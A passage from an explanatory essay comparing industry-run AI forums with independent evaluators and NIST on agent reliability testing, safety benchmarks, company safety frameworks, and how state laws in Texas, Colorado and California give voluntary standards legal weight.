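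Agreement was weaker on numbers. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, while trade associations asked for voluntary guidance that does not prescribe methods. If an agent never fails in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing 99.9% reliability would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing 99.999% would take about 300,000. A company could object to the stricter figure in good faith because of the testing it requires.

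HarmBench, a test published in 2024 by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and university researchers, ran 18 methods of attack against 33 models and defences. The first version of AILuminate, by contrast, asked its questions directly, so a chatbot could earn a good grade and still fail against a determined attacker. But developers could train on HarmBench's public test cases, which AILuminate's hidden prompts prevent. MLCommons began work on a separate test of resistance to attacks the following year, so leaving attacks out of the first version looks more like a decision about what to do first than an attempt to protect its members.

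The clearest difference concerns companies' safety frameworks. In 2024 the Forum published a brief on the components a framework should have, and METR, an independent evaluator, published a comparison of existing ones. METR named each company and quoted its policy, so readers could see who had promised what. The Forum described the components in general terms and did not assess its members against them. Its description may be accurate, but an association funded by six competitors is unlikely to publish a ranking of them.

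In these cases the company forums mostly got the technical points right. They tended to leave out fixed limits and judgements on particular companies, the parts that could disadvantage a member. Three comparisons are too few to establish a pattern, especially as the independent groups also chose their own topics.

### When voluntary documents acquire legal force

None of these documents is binding, but Wallsten and Lam expect the difference between voluntary and binding documents to fade. Courts may treat a NIST document as the measure of reasonable care in negligence suits, and government buyers and insurers may require companies to follow it. The centre has already agreed to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy through the General Services Administration, according to NIST's list of announcements.

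Some state legislators have given NIST's voluntary guidance legal weight. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave similar weight to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and to ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission found unsuitable for its own law. NIST's framework deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. That is reasonable in voluntary advice for every kind of business, but a company that relies on the framework in court has in effect set part of its own legal duty.

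California's law on the most capable models, passed in 2025, requires large developers to explain how they take account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It does not name the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum's reports are an obvious source of these practices. Developers could cite documents they wrote together as evidence of good practice. The law only requires them to explain their approach, so citing the reports would protect them less than the presumption of conformity does in Europe.

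Wallsten and Lam doubt that any one company could capture NIST's work on agents, because the commenters sell too many different things, from models to login systems. They worry more about NIST choosing one company's design, which would give that company a lasting advantage. Several commenters, for example, want agents to have verifiable digital identities and are promoting their own systems for this. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance written for the largest companies could shut out small ones.

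Their argument works for disputes between companies. It is less reassuring when the companies all want the same thing, such as guidance without fixed limits, because then no rival has a reason to complain.

### Speed and access

The best reasons to let companies run forums are speed and knowledge. MCP's designers corrected a serious gap within months, while JTC 21 took two years to produce one standard. Forum members can also test models that nobody else has seen, and may discover a danger before outside researchers know to look for it. They may also speak more frankly in private.

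Speed is a stronger argument for letting company forums write protocols than for letting them set safety limits. Developers notice at once when two programs cannot exchange data, and they have good reason to fix the fault. When a safety test misses a danger, the people who wrote it may not find out until someone has been harmed, and companies have less reason to go looking. Companies can also give others access to their models. Their agreements with NIST's centre allow government staff to test models before release, so people who know the models well can write guidance outside the forums too.

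Outsiders would find a forum's reports easier to trust if the forum named the people who wrote them and let any member publish a dissent. This would add little expense or delay. But it might make the reports vaguer, because companies that expect their disagreements to be published may agree on less.
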